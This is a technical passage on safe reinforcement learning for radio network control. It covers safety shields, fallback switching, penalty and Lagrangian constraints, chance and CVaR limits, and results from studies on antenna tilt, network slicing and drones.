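Alshiekh and colleagues put the shield either before or after the controller's choice of action. A preemptive shield gives the controller a list of safe actions to choose from. It works like action masking, except that the shield recalculates the mask from its model at every step. A post-posed shield lets the controller choose freely and replaces the action only if it is unsafe.

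A post-posed shield suits an operator that buys its controller from a supplier, because it works with a finished policy and needs no access to the controller's software. Its weakness is that, in the basic design, it replaces an unsafe action with an arbitrary safe one that the shield's designers fixed in advance. If +1 is unsafe for an antenna while −1 and 0 are both safe, the shield might substitute −1 and move the antenna in the opposite direction to the one the controller proposed.

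Alshiekh and colleagues therefore suggest that the controller submit a ranking of actions, so that the shield can take the highest-ranked safe one. An antenna-tilt controller has only three actions to rank. If it ranks them all by estimated value, the result is the same as if a preemptive shield had removed the unsafe actions first.

### Absolute and probabilistic shields

The shields described so far are absolute, meaning they block every action that could lead to a violation according to the model. This works for limits on tilt, step size and timing, which the software fully controls, but not for dropped calls. A sudden crowd could push a cell's dropped-call rate above 0.60% after any action, including no change, so an absolute shield would block every action.

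Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, instead compare each action's risk with that of the safest action available. Their shield allows action a if

δ·v(a) ≤ v*,

where v(a) is the lowest probability of a violation that later choices can achieve after a, and v* is the smallest v(a) among the available actions. The operator sets δ between 0 and 1. At 0 the shield blocks nothing, and at 1 it allows only the safest action. At 0.5 it allows any action with up to twice the lowest risk. The table applies this to one antenna, with invented probabilities.

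| Situation | Risk of −1 | Risk of 0 | Risk of +1 | Allowed at δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet night | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.05% | −1 only |
| Normal evening | 2% | 3% | 8% | −1 and 0 |
| Neighbouring site out of service | 20% | 30% | 38% | All three |

A relative limit always permits at least one action, but it is strictest when the risk is negligible and most permissive when every action is risky. Jansen and colleagues also consider a fixed maximum probability, which avoids this problem but can leave the controller with no permitted action. An operator could combine the two by allowing any action with a risk below, say, 1%, applying the relative limit above that, and calling an engineer when even the safest action has a risk above 10%.

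The probabilities also hold only if every later choice is the safest one, so a controller that keeps choosing the riskiest permitted action faces a higher total risk than any single v(a) indicates. The shield calculates risk over only a limited number of steps, because model errors accumulate and a violation becomes almost certain over a long enough period.

In tests on Pac-Man, the shield looked ten steps ahead. During training in a small maze with one ghost, it raised the share of games won from 4% to 84%. With three ghosts in a larger maze, the share rose from 1% to 7%, and with four ghosts the program never won, with or without the shield. Ten steps were too few to keep the program from being surrounded. For the tilt controller, looking ten steps ahead would cover the night before a morning rush but miss a problem that builds up over a week.

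Jansen and colleagues also propose loosening the shield temporarily when the program stops making progress. On a live network, this would let software widen an approved limit, which only a person should do.

### What the guarantee depends on

Alshiekh and colleagues proved that a shielded program never breaks the rule during or after training, whichever learning algorithm it uses. The proof depends on conditions that a mobile network only partly meets.

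The model must include everything the real environment can do. It can be crude, and including behaviour that never happens only makes the shield stricter. Omitting behaviour that does happen is dangerous because, in their construction, an observation that contradicts the model counts as a win for the controller, and the shield permits every action from then on. The proof remains valid because it never covered such an environment, but the network loses its protection just when something unexpected has happened. An operator should treat such an observation as an alarm and hand control to a fallback.

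The shield also needs the current state as input. It can read an antenna's tilt exactly, but it can only estimate a cell's dropped-call rate from noisy hourly counts. The operator can therefore get an absolute guarantee for the tilts but at most a probabilistic one for the dropped calls.

Finally, a safe action must always exist. If a neighbouring site fails, there may be no tilt that keeps a cell below 0.60%. The guarantee in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) explicitly assumes that a controller that can keep the system safe is already available, and that the system starts in a state where that controller works.

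Some research tries to learn the safe states from data instead of deriving them from a given model. In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) look for a set of states from which some policy can stay inside the set for N steps with a probability of at least 1 − ε. For the tilt controller, N steps might cover 24 hours and ε might be 1%. Their method needs no model of how the network responds, but it needs an initial safe set and a suitable numerical description of states and actions. The guarantee covers only a set fixed in advance. A live shield would reuse the same data to search for a safe set and keep enlarging it. Hashimoto and colleagues call that procedure a practical template and claim no guarantee for it without further certification.

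### Choosing between the controller and a safe baseline

In the early work on antenna tilt, Aumayr and colleagues instead call an action safe if it performs at least as well as a baseline, an existing program whose performance the operator already accepts. Their shield collects proposed actions from one or more RL controllers and one or more baselines, and sends one to the network. In their simulation, the baselines were a rule-based program of the kind already in use and a neural network trained offline on past tilt changes.

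They tested two ways for the shield to choose an action. The first uses a separate neural network, trained beforehand, to predict a cell's coverage, capacity and quality risks after each proposed tilt change, given their current values. The shield picks the proposal with the best prediction. The second chooses at random, using a baseline's action with probability k and the controller's action otherwise. k starts close to 1. Every few episodes, the software compares average rewards and, if they have not fallen, lowers k by a fixed amount (0.1 in the main tests).

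Early in training, both methods kept the controller close to the baseline, while an unrestricted controller did much worse. With the prediction method, the controller slightly outperformed the baseline during this period. Having two baselines also helped, even though the offline neural network performed worse than the rule-based program, because the prediction method could pick the better proposal each time. The shield slightly delayed learning. Each result is an average of six simulator runs, and the tests focused on early training.

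The prediction method compares proposals only with each other, so it picks the least bad one even if every proposal would push dropped calls above 0.60%. It also predicts each cell separately, so it can miss coverage gaps that several changes create together. The simulated test favoured the method because the prediction network was trained on data from the same simulator. However, Aumayr and colleagues report similar performance from a version trained on historical data from a real network, which suggests that an operator could build one from its own records.

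The lottery protects the network less, because its outcome does not depend on the action itself. When k has fallen to 0.5, half of the controller's actions reach the network unchecked, including random ones. The formula also never raises k, so if the controller performs well for weeks and then fails after a new building goes up, control does not return to the baseline.

When safety is defined by a baseline, the operator doesn't have to model the network in detail, but any faults in the baseline are accepted too. If the existing rules let a cell drop 0.65% of its calls, a controller that does the same counts as safe. Aumayr and colleagues say the main limitation of their approach is that it needs a safe baseline.

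### Writing the rule in logic

*Safe RAN control* (Nikou, Mujumdar and colleagues, 2021), another Ericsson study, removed the dependence on a baseline. It applied temporal logic to antenna tilt so that an engineer could state directly which network conditions were unacceptable.

An RL program trains in a simulator and records what each action does. Since the state contains 15 to 45 measurements, the software keeps only those that the rule mentions and sorts their values into a few bins, such as low and high. It uses the records to build a model of how likely each action is to lead from one combination of bins to another, then searches this model for sequences that break the rule. The shield blocks an action if it has a 10% chance of leading into such a sequence.

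The simulated network had 21 cells and 2,000 phones. Under a rule on signal-to-interference ratio, coverage and quality, the share of safe states rose from 76% without the shield to 81.6% with it. A second test appears to have used a rule on coverage, quality and signals that reach too far, and there the shield cut the number of unsafe states from 994 to 639. The shield removed less than a quarter of the unsafe states in the first test and about a third in the second.

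Nikou and colleagues point to the 10% threshold as one reason that so many remained. An action with a 9% risk passes, and such risks accumulate over repeated actions. If a controller takes 20 actions that each carry an independent 5% risk, there is a 64% chance of at least one violation. A stricter threshold would block more of these actions. The shield could even block every action with a non-zero risk, but then few actions in a noisy network would pass.

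The model is another likely cause, because once coverage is sorted into bins, the software can't distinguish a barely acceptable cell from one with plenty of margin. The discarded measurements might also have given early warning of a violation. The researchers left assessing how much this reduces accuracy to later work. In some states there may also have been no safe action, since adjusting tilt cannot correct every problem caused by where the phones are.

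The study also shows how easily a formal rule can differ from what an engineer means. In words, the first rule is that the three measures never deteriorate together. The printed formula is much stricter. It requires all three to be good at all times, so a cell with poor coverage alone would violate it. In words, the second rule is that the antenna's signal never reaches too far, but its formula requires this only at some point in time. An operator should test a formal rule on a few known good and bad situations before a shield enforces it. When a rule left no safe action, Nikou and colleagues rewrote it by trial and error.

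### Shields from 2025 and 2026

Later studies have dealt with some of these weaknesses, mostly outside mobile networks. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem that a shield with a cautious model blocks too many actions. Its shield keeps bounds on unknown quantities and tightens them as measurements arrive.

The main example is a train that must stop before a fixed point. A train travelling at speed v and braking at rate b stops in a distance of v²/2b. At 40 metres per second, if the guaranteed braking rate is only 0.5 metres per second squared, the shield has to start braking 1,600 metres before the point. If measurements show that the brakes achieve at least 0.8, the distance falls to 1,000 metres. An expert proves in advance that the controller is safe for any valid bounds, so the software doesn't need a new proof each time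 the bounds change. Because the measurements are noisy, the resulting guarantee is probabilistic.

A tilt shield could use the same approach to bound the effect of one degree of tilt on dropped calls. It might start by assuming that a one-degree step can add up to 0.12 percentage points to the dropped-call rate, then lower this bound to 0.06 as results come in. Because a mobile network changes over time, the shield could also loosen its bounds as the data ages. Feng and colleagues do something similar for a train on track of unknown slope, loosening the bound as the train moves away from where it took the measurement. The fixed limits on range and step size should still apply, whatever the adaptive bounds allow.

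*Enabling Safety-Critical Wireless Communications via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies a shield to simulated drones that serve as flying base stations and must stay at least 30 metres apart. Each drone's controller chooses its movement, radio channel and power. If the shield predicts that a movement will bring two drones too close or use too much energy, it makes the drone hover and cuts its transmissions.

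Over 100 test episodes, the shielded drones never broke the distance limit. Two unshielded controllers had violation rates of 10% when trained with penalties for violations and 19.99% when trained without them. The shielded system carried 50 megabits per second, compared with about 65 for each of the others. It was also trained by a different method, so these differences don't isolate the effect of the shield. A comparison during training isolates it better because it used the same controller with and without the shield. Without the shield, the controller also learned to keep its distance, but only after simulated collisions, and its throughput settled at about 48 megabits per second, compared with 55 with the shield.

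The shield enforced the distance between drones but not the delivery of safety messages, a limit that the controllers had only learned in training. When Peng and colleagues flew up to ten drones with controllers trained for five, the drones still kept apart, but the share of safety messages delivered fell from 84% with six drones to 52% with ten, because there were too few radio channels. The perfect record on distance also assumes that every drone reliably receives the others' positions over a reserved channel, since the shield needs those positions to make its check.

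Hovering is a good substitute action for a drone because it is nearly always available and takes effect at once. The closest equivalent for an antenna is to leave the tilt unchanged, which is usually but not always safe.

### Switching to a fallback in unfamiliar conditions

A shield that checks single actions depends on its model, which is least reliable in the same unfamiliar conditions that cause the controller to make mistakes. Another approach is to detect these conditions and switch the whole task to a simpler program. Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020) studied this approach in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using video streaming, where a learned program chooses the quality of each piece of video.

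The paper compares three signals of uncertainty: how far recent observations differ from the training data, how much several separately trained policies disagree about the next action, and how much several estimates of future reward disagree. In the preliminary results, the learned program beat simple rules when network conditions resembled those in its training and lost to them when conditions differed, which is a reason to switch between the two.

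The first signal can raise false alarms. On a public holiday, for example, the 36 cells may look unlike anything in the training data even though the usual tilts still work. The signals based on disagreement ignore differences that do not affect the policies or the estimates but, like any comparison of models, they miss errors that the models share.

Switching between the controller and the rule-based fallback too often also causes problems. If a detector raises a false alarm on 1% of the controller's 864 daily decisions, there will be nearly nine false alarms a day, or about one every three hours. Suppose the controller would tilt the antennas to 6 degrees and the fallback would tilt them to 4. At four changes an hour, moving all 36 antennas from one tilt to the other takes 18 hours. If every alarm switched the whole area, the antennas would never settle at either tilt, and nobody could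 tell from the results which program worked better.

The operator can reduce this by switching only the affected cells and by requiring several alarms in a row. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would occur once in a million sets of three decisions. In practice they cluster because unusual conditions last for hours, so the improvement is smaller. Waiting for three hourly alarms also delays a necessary switch by two hours. Severe signs, such as a cell dropping 40 calls in an hour, should therefore trigger the fallback immediately.

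Returning control to the RL agent needs a stricter test than taking it away, for example 24 hours without an alarm. Otherwise the system can switch back and forth around a single threshold. If the test is too strict, the network stays on the fallback and loses both the benefit of RL and the data that would make the new conditions familiar.

### Oscillation and overcautious substitutes

Shield designers usually aim for minimum interference, meaning the shield acts only when the controller is about to take an unsafe action. Jin and colleagues warn that this can make a system oscillate at the edge of the safe region. Suppose the tilt controller keeps selecting 6 degrees for a cell where the predicted upper bound is close to the 0.60% limit. In one hour the bound is 0.59%, and the shield allows the step from 5 to 6. An hour later it is 0.61%, and the shield moves the antenna back to 5. The cycle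 can repeat all day, and every change disturbs the neighbouring cells.

A gap between the two thresholds would prevent most of this. The shield could return the antenna to 5 degrees when the bound passes 0.60%, but allow 6 degrees again only once the bound has fallen below 0.55%. The operator could also set a minimum time between reversals, like the three-second rule for the valve in the water tank. With that minimum, the shield has to plan further ahead, because it can't quickly correct a step that turns out badly.

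Replacing unsafe actions with cautious ones can also stop the controller from achieving anything. Jin and colleagues trained a program to cross a small grid, then placed new obstacles in its path. With an ordinary shield that replaced unsafe moves with "stop", the program never hit an obstacle but stood still in front of one indefinitely. Their shield checks whether the program will remain safe over the next few steps. If not, it simulates alternative moves with the shield active and picks the one with the best expected reward. When the shield checked one step beyond the current move, the program reached the goal by routes about 6% longer than the shortest. Checking two steps beyond reduced this to about 5% but raised the computing time from 1.15 to 1.76 seconds per step.

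In a second grid, the obstacle was a gate that opened after a short time. The plain "stop" shield did best because it happened to make the agent wait in the right place. The test grids had at most 49 squares, and the claim that the method finds the best route holds only if nothing in the environment moves. A few seconds of computing would be fine for a tilt controller that acts hourly, but a link-adaptation controller that acts every few milliseconds would need a shield whose outputs the operator has calculated in advance and stored in a table.

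### Learning from the proposed or the executed action

When a shield replaces an action, the controller receives a reward for something it did not choose. Suppose the controller proposes +1, the shield substitutes "no change", and the reward is −0.11. The controller can safely record that "no change" earned −0.11, because that was the action executed. Aumayr and colleagues make this possible by having the shield report the executed action to the controllers. As with masking, however, the controller learns nothing about +1 and may keep proposing it.

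Alshiekh and colleagues describe two ways to update the proposed action as well. The controller can assign it the same reward, in this case −0.11. It then learns that proposing +1 is about as good as proposing no change, which is true only while the shield replaces +1. Or the controller can assign +1 a penalty and learn to avoid it. Some unsafe actions may remain in the final policy even with the penalty, so the shield, like a mask, has to stay in place after training with either method.

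The best method varied between the experiments. In a large grid with a moving opponent, only a program that ranked three actions and received no penalties found the best route. In a smaller grid, a shielded program with penalties reached the highest score, but an unshielded program with only large penalties did not.

Penalties for blocked actions are a particular problem when the shield is overcautious or adaptive. Suppose the shield blocks +1 for a month and then allows it after better measurements. The controller may never try +1 because of the accumulated penalties, even though it is now safe and might reduce dropped calls. Giving the blocked action the same reward as its substitute has a related fault, because the old records for +1 actually describe the substitute. Alshiekh and colleagues' proof that learning still converges requires the shield to choose substitutes consistently over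 time, and a shield that keeps changing its bounds may not. For the 36 cells, the operator would do better to train on executed actions only, log blocked proposals separately, and have the controller rank all three actions so that the shield can pick the highest-ranked safe one.

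## Training the controller to respect limits

A shield works even if the controller has learned nothing about the limits, but a controller that keeps proposing blocked actions achieves little. Developers can also build the limits into training, so that the policy learns to avoid harmful actions.

### Penalties in the reward

The simplest method is to subtract a penalty from the reward. The controller then maximises r − w·c, where r is the reward, c is a cost such as the dropped-call rate, and w is a fixed weight. Suppose the tilt controller could learn any of three policies, and its reward is the percentage gain in download speed:

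| Policy | Speed gain | Dropped calls | Score at w = 40 | Score at w = 50 | Score at w = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 0.50% | −10.0 | −15.0 | −20.0 |
| B | 13% | 0.58% | −10.2 | −16.0 | −21.8 |
| C | 20% | 0.70% | −8.0 | −15.0 | −22.0 |

Of the three, B is the best that meets the 0.60% limit, but no weight selects it. With a weight below 50, C scores highest and breaks the limit. With a weight above 50, A scores highest, and customers lose three points of speed for a safety margin the operator did not request.

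Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove that the same thing happens in the continuous problem of minimising cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x no higher than a limit ε between 0 and 1. The solution is x = arcsin ε. With a penalty of weight w, the program minimises cos x + w·sin x instead, and that curve is always lowest at an end of the range. Any weight below 1 gives x = π/2, which breaks the limit, and any weight above 1 gives x = 0, which is needlessly cautious.

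Even where a suitable weight exists, it is hard to find, because developers cannot read it directly from the limit they want. In an example that Ramirez and colleagues reproduce, developers needed seven full training runs to find a weight that removed about half of a neural network's parameters. A weight is also hard to audit, because lowering it looks like routine tuning, whereas relaxing the limit from 0.60% to 0.65% is a visible decision.

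The right penalty weight can also change during training. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) found that tasks with higher rewards needed larger penalties, and rewards rise as a program learns. A weight large enough for the end of training may be so large at the start that training teaches the program to stay within the limit but not to earn reward.

Penalising only the excess over the limit works better in theory. According to *CSPO* (2026), a smooth penalty, such as the square of the excess, typically matches the original problem only as the weight approaches infinity. Some penalties with a sharp corner at the limit can match it with a finite weight, under extra conditions. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) proves that a large enough penalty on runs that exceed a limit can keep their probability below a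 chosen level α. The weight has to be at least

(reward gap) / (α × limit),

where the reward gap is how much reward the program gives up by respecting the limit. If one cell may drop 288 calls a day, α is 5% and the gap is 20, the weight must be at least 20 / (0.05 × 288) = 1.4 per dropped call. However, nobody knows the gap before training, and the proof covers only the best possible policy, which training may not find.

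### Stating the limit separately

Constrained RL keeps the limit out of the reward. Its standard model is the constrained Markov decision process, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026), a survey, defines as the usual RL problem with one or more added costs and limits:

maximise E[Σ γᵗrₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ d.

E is the expected value, rₜ and cₜ are the reward and cost at step t, and d is the limit. Ericsson's proposal to 3GPP separates targets from constraints in the same way. *SLA-Safe Energy Control for AI-Native NG-RAN Using Stability-Aware Constrained PPO* (2026) applies the model to base stations. Its controller reduces energy use subject to limits on average delay, average throughput and breaches of the service-level agreement (SLA), the performance that a contract promises.

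Developers have to divide an average limit per step by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor, to get the limit d that they enter (*TRC*, 2023). At γ = 0.9, a limit of 0.60% an hour becomes d = 6.0%. A supplier who entered 0.60% instead would train the tilt controller to meet an average limit of 0.06%, which it could never reach.

The usual way to solve the problem is to replace the fixed weight with a multiplier λ that changes during training. With J_r for the expected reward and J_c for the expected cost of policy π, the controller maximises the Lagrangian

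L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ·(J_c(π) − d),

and the software regularly updates the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η·(J_c(π) − d)).

The step size η sets how fast the multiplier λ changes. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the cycle in which the software runs a policy for a while, compares the result with the requirement, and raises or lowers λ accordingly.

Suppose the tilt controller starts with λ = 1 and η = 5, and the developers express both the cost and the limit as hourly averages in percentage points. A certain one-degree step would raise the reward by 0.12 and dropped calls by 0.10 points. Its net value is 0.12 − 1 × 0.10 = +0.02, so the controller takes it. The average dropped-call rate turns out to be 0.70%, and the first update gives

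λ = 1 + 5 × (0.70 − 0.60) = 1.5.

The step is now worth 0.12 − 1.5 × 0.10 = −0.03, and the controller learns to avoid it. The rate falls to 0.56%, and the second update gives

λ = 1.5 + 5 × (0.56 − 0.60) = 1.3.

The step is still not worth taking, because its value is −0.01. But if the rate stays at 0.56%, a third update lowers λ to 1.1, which raises the step's value to +0.01, and the controller starts taking it again.

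This kind of swing is a known weakness. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to delay, because the multiplier reacts only after a violation and then overshoots. The paper adds a penalty on the square of the violation, which takes effect immediately. In the cosine problem, the Lagrangian method found the right answer at every limit Ramirez and colleagues tested, but only when they damped changes in the multiplier.

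With the three policies in the table, the multiplier would hover around 50 while training alternated between A and C. Equal time on each gives an average speed gain of 15% and an average dropped-call rate of 0.60%. This mix meets the limit and beats B, although the network's dropped-call rate is above 0.60% half the time.

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) restricts each policy update instead. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) introduced the method, and *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) outlines it plainly. The software collects data with the current policy and uses them to estimate how a small policy change would affect reward and cost. It then picks the change with the highest estimated reward that keeps the estimated cost within the limit and the new policy inside a trust region, where action probabilities differ only slightly from the current ones.

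The small steps matter because the estimates rely on data from the current policy and become unreliable as the new policy moves further from it. A stricter form of the update provably satisfies the limit, but its steps are too small to be practical. The practical form may exceed the limit, but by no more than a calculable amount.

### What an average limit allows

Both methods normally limit an expected value, which can hide a bad hour just as a daily average can. A cell that drops 0.50% of its calls for 23 hours and 2.0% for one hour averages 0.5625%, inside the 0.60% limit. The expected value also averages over days, so a policy can meet the limit in training and still fail badly on one day in twenty. Other forms of limit judge the same day differently:

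| Form of limit | Example | Result for this day |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Mean rate of at most 0.60% | Passes, at 0.5625% |
| Per step | At most 0.60% in every hour | Fails in one hour |
| Chance constraint | At most 0.60% in at least 95% of hours | Passes, with 95.8% of hours |
| Conditional value at risk | Worst 5% of hours average at most 1.0% | Fails, at 1.75% |

A chance constraint limits how often bad results occur but not how bad they are. The day would still meet the constraint if the cell had dropped 20% of its calls in the bad hour. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst results, so it would rise to 16.75%. *TRC* replaces CPO's limit on the average with a limit on CVaR.

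Each alternative needs more information than a limit on the average does. For a per-step limit, the software has to predict how much each action will count against the limit in each state, or learn a separate multiplier for every state. A neural network can supply those multipliers, but according to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, using one makes the swings during training worse. Measurement noise is also a problem for antenna tilt, because a normal cell drops more than twelve calls in about 21% of hours by chance alone. A per-step limit therefore has to apply to an estimate of the underlying rate or use a higher threshold.

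A chance constraint requires an estimate of how widely results vary. The usual 95% margin of 1.645 standard deviations assumes a normal distribution. Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution, requires a margin of 4.36 standard deviations. CVaR depends on rare events, so estimating it takes a lot of data. A year of daily results contains only about 18 days from the worst 5%.

*inRAN* (Zhao, Zhang and Liu, 2026) tested a chance constraint on a small 5G network with a real radio link. A laptop sent images to a server that identified objects in them, and a program chose how much radio capacity to give this service. The constraint required at least 70% of responses to arrive within 500 milliseconds. The program used Bayesian learning rather than RL. It trained ten small models on different samples of the data, measured uncertainty by how much they disagreed, and kept updating them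 while it controlled the network.

Over 300 rounds of control, the program met the constraint 92.67% of the time, compared with 77.33% for a method that relied on a fixed table of earlier measurements and 55.67% for one that only added a penalty for violations. The program therefore missed the constraint in 22 rounds, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as guaranteed. They attribute the misses of all three methods to unforeseeable changes in the network.

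### Improving on the existing policy

Safe policy improvement tries to improve on the operator's current policy using only recorded data. One version, baseline bootstrapping, counts how often each action appears in the records under similar conditions. If the count is below a threshold, the new policy keeps the old policy's probability for that action. It can redistribute only the remaining probability among the other actions.

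Suppose that in a certain state the rule-based tilt program chose −1, 0 and +1 with probabilities of 2%, 86% and 12%, and the records contain 20, 860 and 120 examples. With a threshold of 50, the new policy must keep −1 at 2%. It can move the other 98% to whichever of 0 and +1 has the higher estimated value. With a threshold of 200, the new policy would also have to keep +1 at 12%. That would leave 0 at 86%, so the new policy would be identical to the old one.

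*Remote Electrical Tilt Optimization via Safe Reinforcement Learning* applied this method to a simulated network with 21 cells and 2,000 phones. With 100 records from a rule-based program and a threshold of 100, the average reward rose from −0.219 to −0.151. The best known policy scored −0.141, so the new policy closed about 87% of the gap. The average of the worst 5% of runs improved from −0.309 to −0.224. In the worst cell, the reward apparently rose from −0.626 to −0.295, assuming the printed table is missing a minus sign.

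The choice of baseline affected the results more than the method's improvement on it. When the baseline was a half-trained neural network instead of the rules, the method raised its reward from −0.327 to −0.278, which was still worse than the original rules. With the rule-based baseline, results for the worst cell varied erratically as the threshold changed. The rules nearly always pick the same action in a given state, so the records contain few examples of other actions. The printed counting formula is also doubtful, because it sums the distances between states and so gives the most weight to the least similar records.

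This type of guarantee covers the reward, not a separate limit. If the reward leaves out dropped calls, the new policy can improve on the old one and still drop more than 0.60% of calls. The simulated network was also static, but a real network may change after the operator collects the records.

More recent work stays close to the data in other ways. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobility Robustness Optimization* (2025) used two methods to train controllers for handover offsets from records. Conservative Q-learning lowers its estimates for actions that the data do not support, while a Decision Transformer learns which actions tended to precede high rewards. The Decision Transformer was more robust when more data was available. *Selecting Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Stochastic Network Control* (2026) adds that the records must include enough cases that led to high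 rewards, which cautious operators may not have.

According to the same paper, a policy trained offline will probably need further tuning and exploration on the real network. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that starting offline does not avoid the safety problem and recommends deploying such a policy only behind a safety gate. Off-policy evaluation cannot protect customers once a policy starts exploring.

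### Violations while the controller learns

For an operator that wants to train a controller on a live network, the number of violations during training matters as much as the quality of the final policy. According to the 6G survey, Lagrangian methods satisfy a limit only in expectation and only once training has converged. In *A DRL-Driven Optimization of RAN Slice Resource Partitioning for V2X SLA Compliance* (2026), which divides radio capacity between vehicle services and ordinary broadband, violations followed the usual pattern of being frequent in early episodes and isolated later.

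*OnSlicing* (Liu, Choi and Han, 2021) aimed to avoid those early violations. The system ran three network slices, one each for augmented reality, high-definition video and the remote control of devices, on a testbed with 4G and 5G base stations and three smartphones. Each slice had its own controller, which chose how much radio, transport and computing capacity to use and received a higher reward for using less. The baseline was a rule-based program that looked up the smallest allocation known to work for each level of traffic.

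Each controller first learned offline to imitate the baseline, so that it started live learning with similar performance. It then trained with a Lagrangian multiplier. A separate switch handed control back to the baseline for the rest of the day whenever

(cost so far) + μ + ησ ≥ (the day's cost budget),

where μ is the cost that the baseline is expected to cause in the rest of the day, σ is the standard deviation of that prediction, and η sets how cautious the switch is. The tilt operator could use the same rule with a budget of 288 dropped calls per cell per day. Suppose that by 18:00 a cell has dropped 215 calls, and the rule-based program would be expected to drop 60 more, with a standard deviation of 8. At η = 2, the total is 215 + 60 + 16 = 291, so the rules take over until midnight.

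Liu and colleagues report an average violation rate of 0.06% during learning, with brief peaks of up to 1%. After learning, the controllers used 20.19% of the available resources without violations, while the baseline used 52.18%. An RL controller with a fixed penalty and no such safeguards violated its agreements more than 30% of the time during learning.

These results came from an accelerated test in which each decision took five seconds instead of the 15 minutes typical of a live network. The controllers usually converged within 100,000 decisions, which would take almost three years at 15-minute intervals. Liu and colleagues, however, expect weeks or months, and live traffic could change completely in that time.

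Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Causal Online Learning of Safe Regions in Cloud Radio Access Networks*, counted the unsafe changes that constrained RL makes without such a head start. In their simulation, a program chose the processing power and memory of servers that had to respond within 50 milliseconds. CPO made about 60,300 unsafe changes before it converged, and PPO-Lagrangian, which combines a multiplier with a common training algorithm, made about 63,300. When the load changed over time, CPO made 23,400 and PPO-Lagrangian made 64,300. The 36-cell controller makes at most 96 changes a day, so it would need more than 600 days to make 60,000 changes of any kind.

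The test was harsh because both algorithms started untrained and earned more reward for using less processing power and memory. In the simulation, using none of either resource gives a response time of at least 175 milliseconds, so the reward conflicted directly with the limit. A controller already trained in a simulator would probably cause far fewer violations, but neither algorithm mathematically guarantees this.

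Hammar and colleagues' own method made about 6 unsafe changes in the first scenario and 20 in the second. It learns which settings are safe rather than searching for the best one. It first monitors the system without changing anything. It then estimates a safe region using a diagram of which variables influence which others, and tests the settings in that region that have the most uncertainty relative to their cost. An RL controller could later work within the region.

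Hammar and colleagues also ran the method on a 5G testbed with four base stations and simulated radio links, after 168 hours of passive measurement. For a threshold that controls handovers, the measurements covered the whole range, and the program made almost no unsafe changes. For processing power, the measurements covered only 0.6 to 1.0 processor cores out of a range of 0.3 to 3, and the program made several unsafe changes. The researchers did not test CPO or PPO-Lagrangian on the testbed because 60,000 changes would have taken more than 250 hours.

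Some developers avoid live learning by measuring every option beforehand. *DRL-driven RAN Slicing Management* (2026) tested 20 ways of dividing capacity under two traffic loads, for three hours each, and trained its controller on the resulting 1,440 samples. The tests ran on a testbed, so no customer was exposed to a bad choice. This method suits a problem with 40 combinations of action and load, but not a tilt controller choosing among about a million joint actions every hour.

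### Trained-in and external limits

A trained-in limit can reduce performance less than an external one because the policy can account for it when planning. Before a morning rush, for example, a trained tilt controller can move antennas back in the least harmful order, before a shield has to override its actions. But a trained-in limit holds only statistically and in conditions similar to those in training. Engineers also can't find it by inspecting the neural network, whereas they can read, test and change an external rule in minutes.

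OnSlicing provides the clearest comparison, because Liu and colleagues removed the external switch and kept the rest:

| Version during learning | Resource use | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Training and predictive switch | 29.07% | 0.06% |
| Training, with a switch only after the budget is exceeded | 30.81% | 0.33% |
| Training alone | 29.64% | 2.94% |
| Training and a switch with badly distorted predictions | 52.91% | 1.03% |

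The predictive switch cut violations by a factor of about 50 without increasing resource use. External limits therefore need not reduce performance when they act rarely and at the right time. The last row shows that with poor predictions, the switch overrode the controllers so often that resource use was about the same as the baseline's, and there were still more violations than with the simple switch.

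A second test in the same paper shows how an external correction can itself cause harm. When the slices together requested more capacity than existed, one version scaled down every request. This fully enforced the capacity limit but did not account for the service agreements, and violations rose to 3.66%. Another version used a trained component that adjusted each request to account for the slice's performance. It had no violations, but used 20.2% of the resources instead of 18.2%.

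External limits can also be more reliable in unfamiliar conditions. When Peng and colleagues tested with more drones than they had used in training, the drones still met the distance limit enforced by a shield, but not the message-delivery limit learned in training.

*SafeSlice* (Nagib, Abou-Zeid and Hassanein, 2025) combined the two approaches for slices that carried virtual-reality games. The reward falls steeply as a slice's average delay approaches its limit, which trains the policy to keep a margin. A safety layer predicts the delay that each proposed allocation would cause and uses projection to correct any that would exceed the limit. In simulations with real gaming traffic, this reduced short-term violations by up to 93.24% and resource use by up to 22.13% compared with other methods. These are the largest reductions, and they do not show how many violations remained. The short-term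 limit applies to the average delay of all users in a slice, so a single player could have a much longer delay without violating it.

An operator can change a limit in the external layer without retraining the policy. The policy can adapt to the new limit if it receives the limit as an input, as in OnSlicing, and was trained with different values. Otherwise, the external layer will override the policy's actions more often until the supplier retrains it.

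For the 36 cells, the range, step and rate limits can stay outside the policy, but the dropped-call limit should be built into training and also enforced by the shield. The supplier could train the controller to keep dropped calls to an average of 0.55% and meet a CVaR limit for bad hours, while the shield applies the 0.60% limit to each proposed change. The lower training target keeps the shield from intervening constantly. The operator should record the share of proposed changes in which the shield intervenes, because a rise means that either the policy or the shield's predictions no longer fit the network.

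The operator should also ask the supplier for results with each safeguard switched off in turn. *SlicePlanner* (2026) makes this kind of comparison, testing a slicing system against versions that lack its learned rules or its checks and rollback after each change, and against an ordinary RL controller. A low violation rate could come entirely from the shield, and without such a test the operator would learn only when the shield failed that the policy had never respected the limit.

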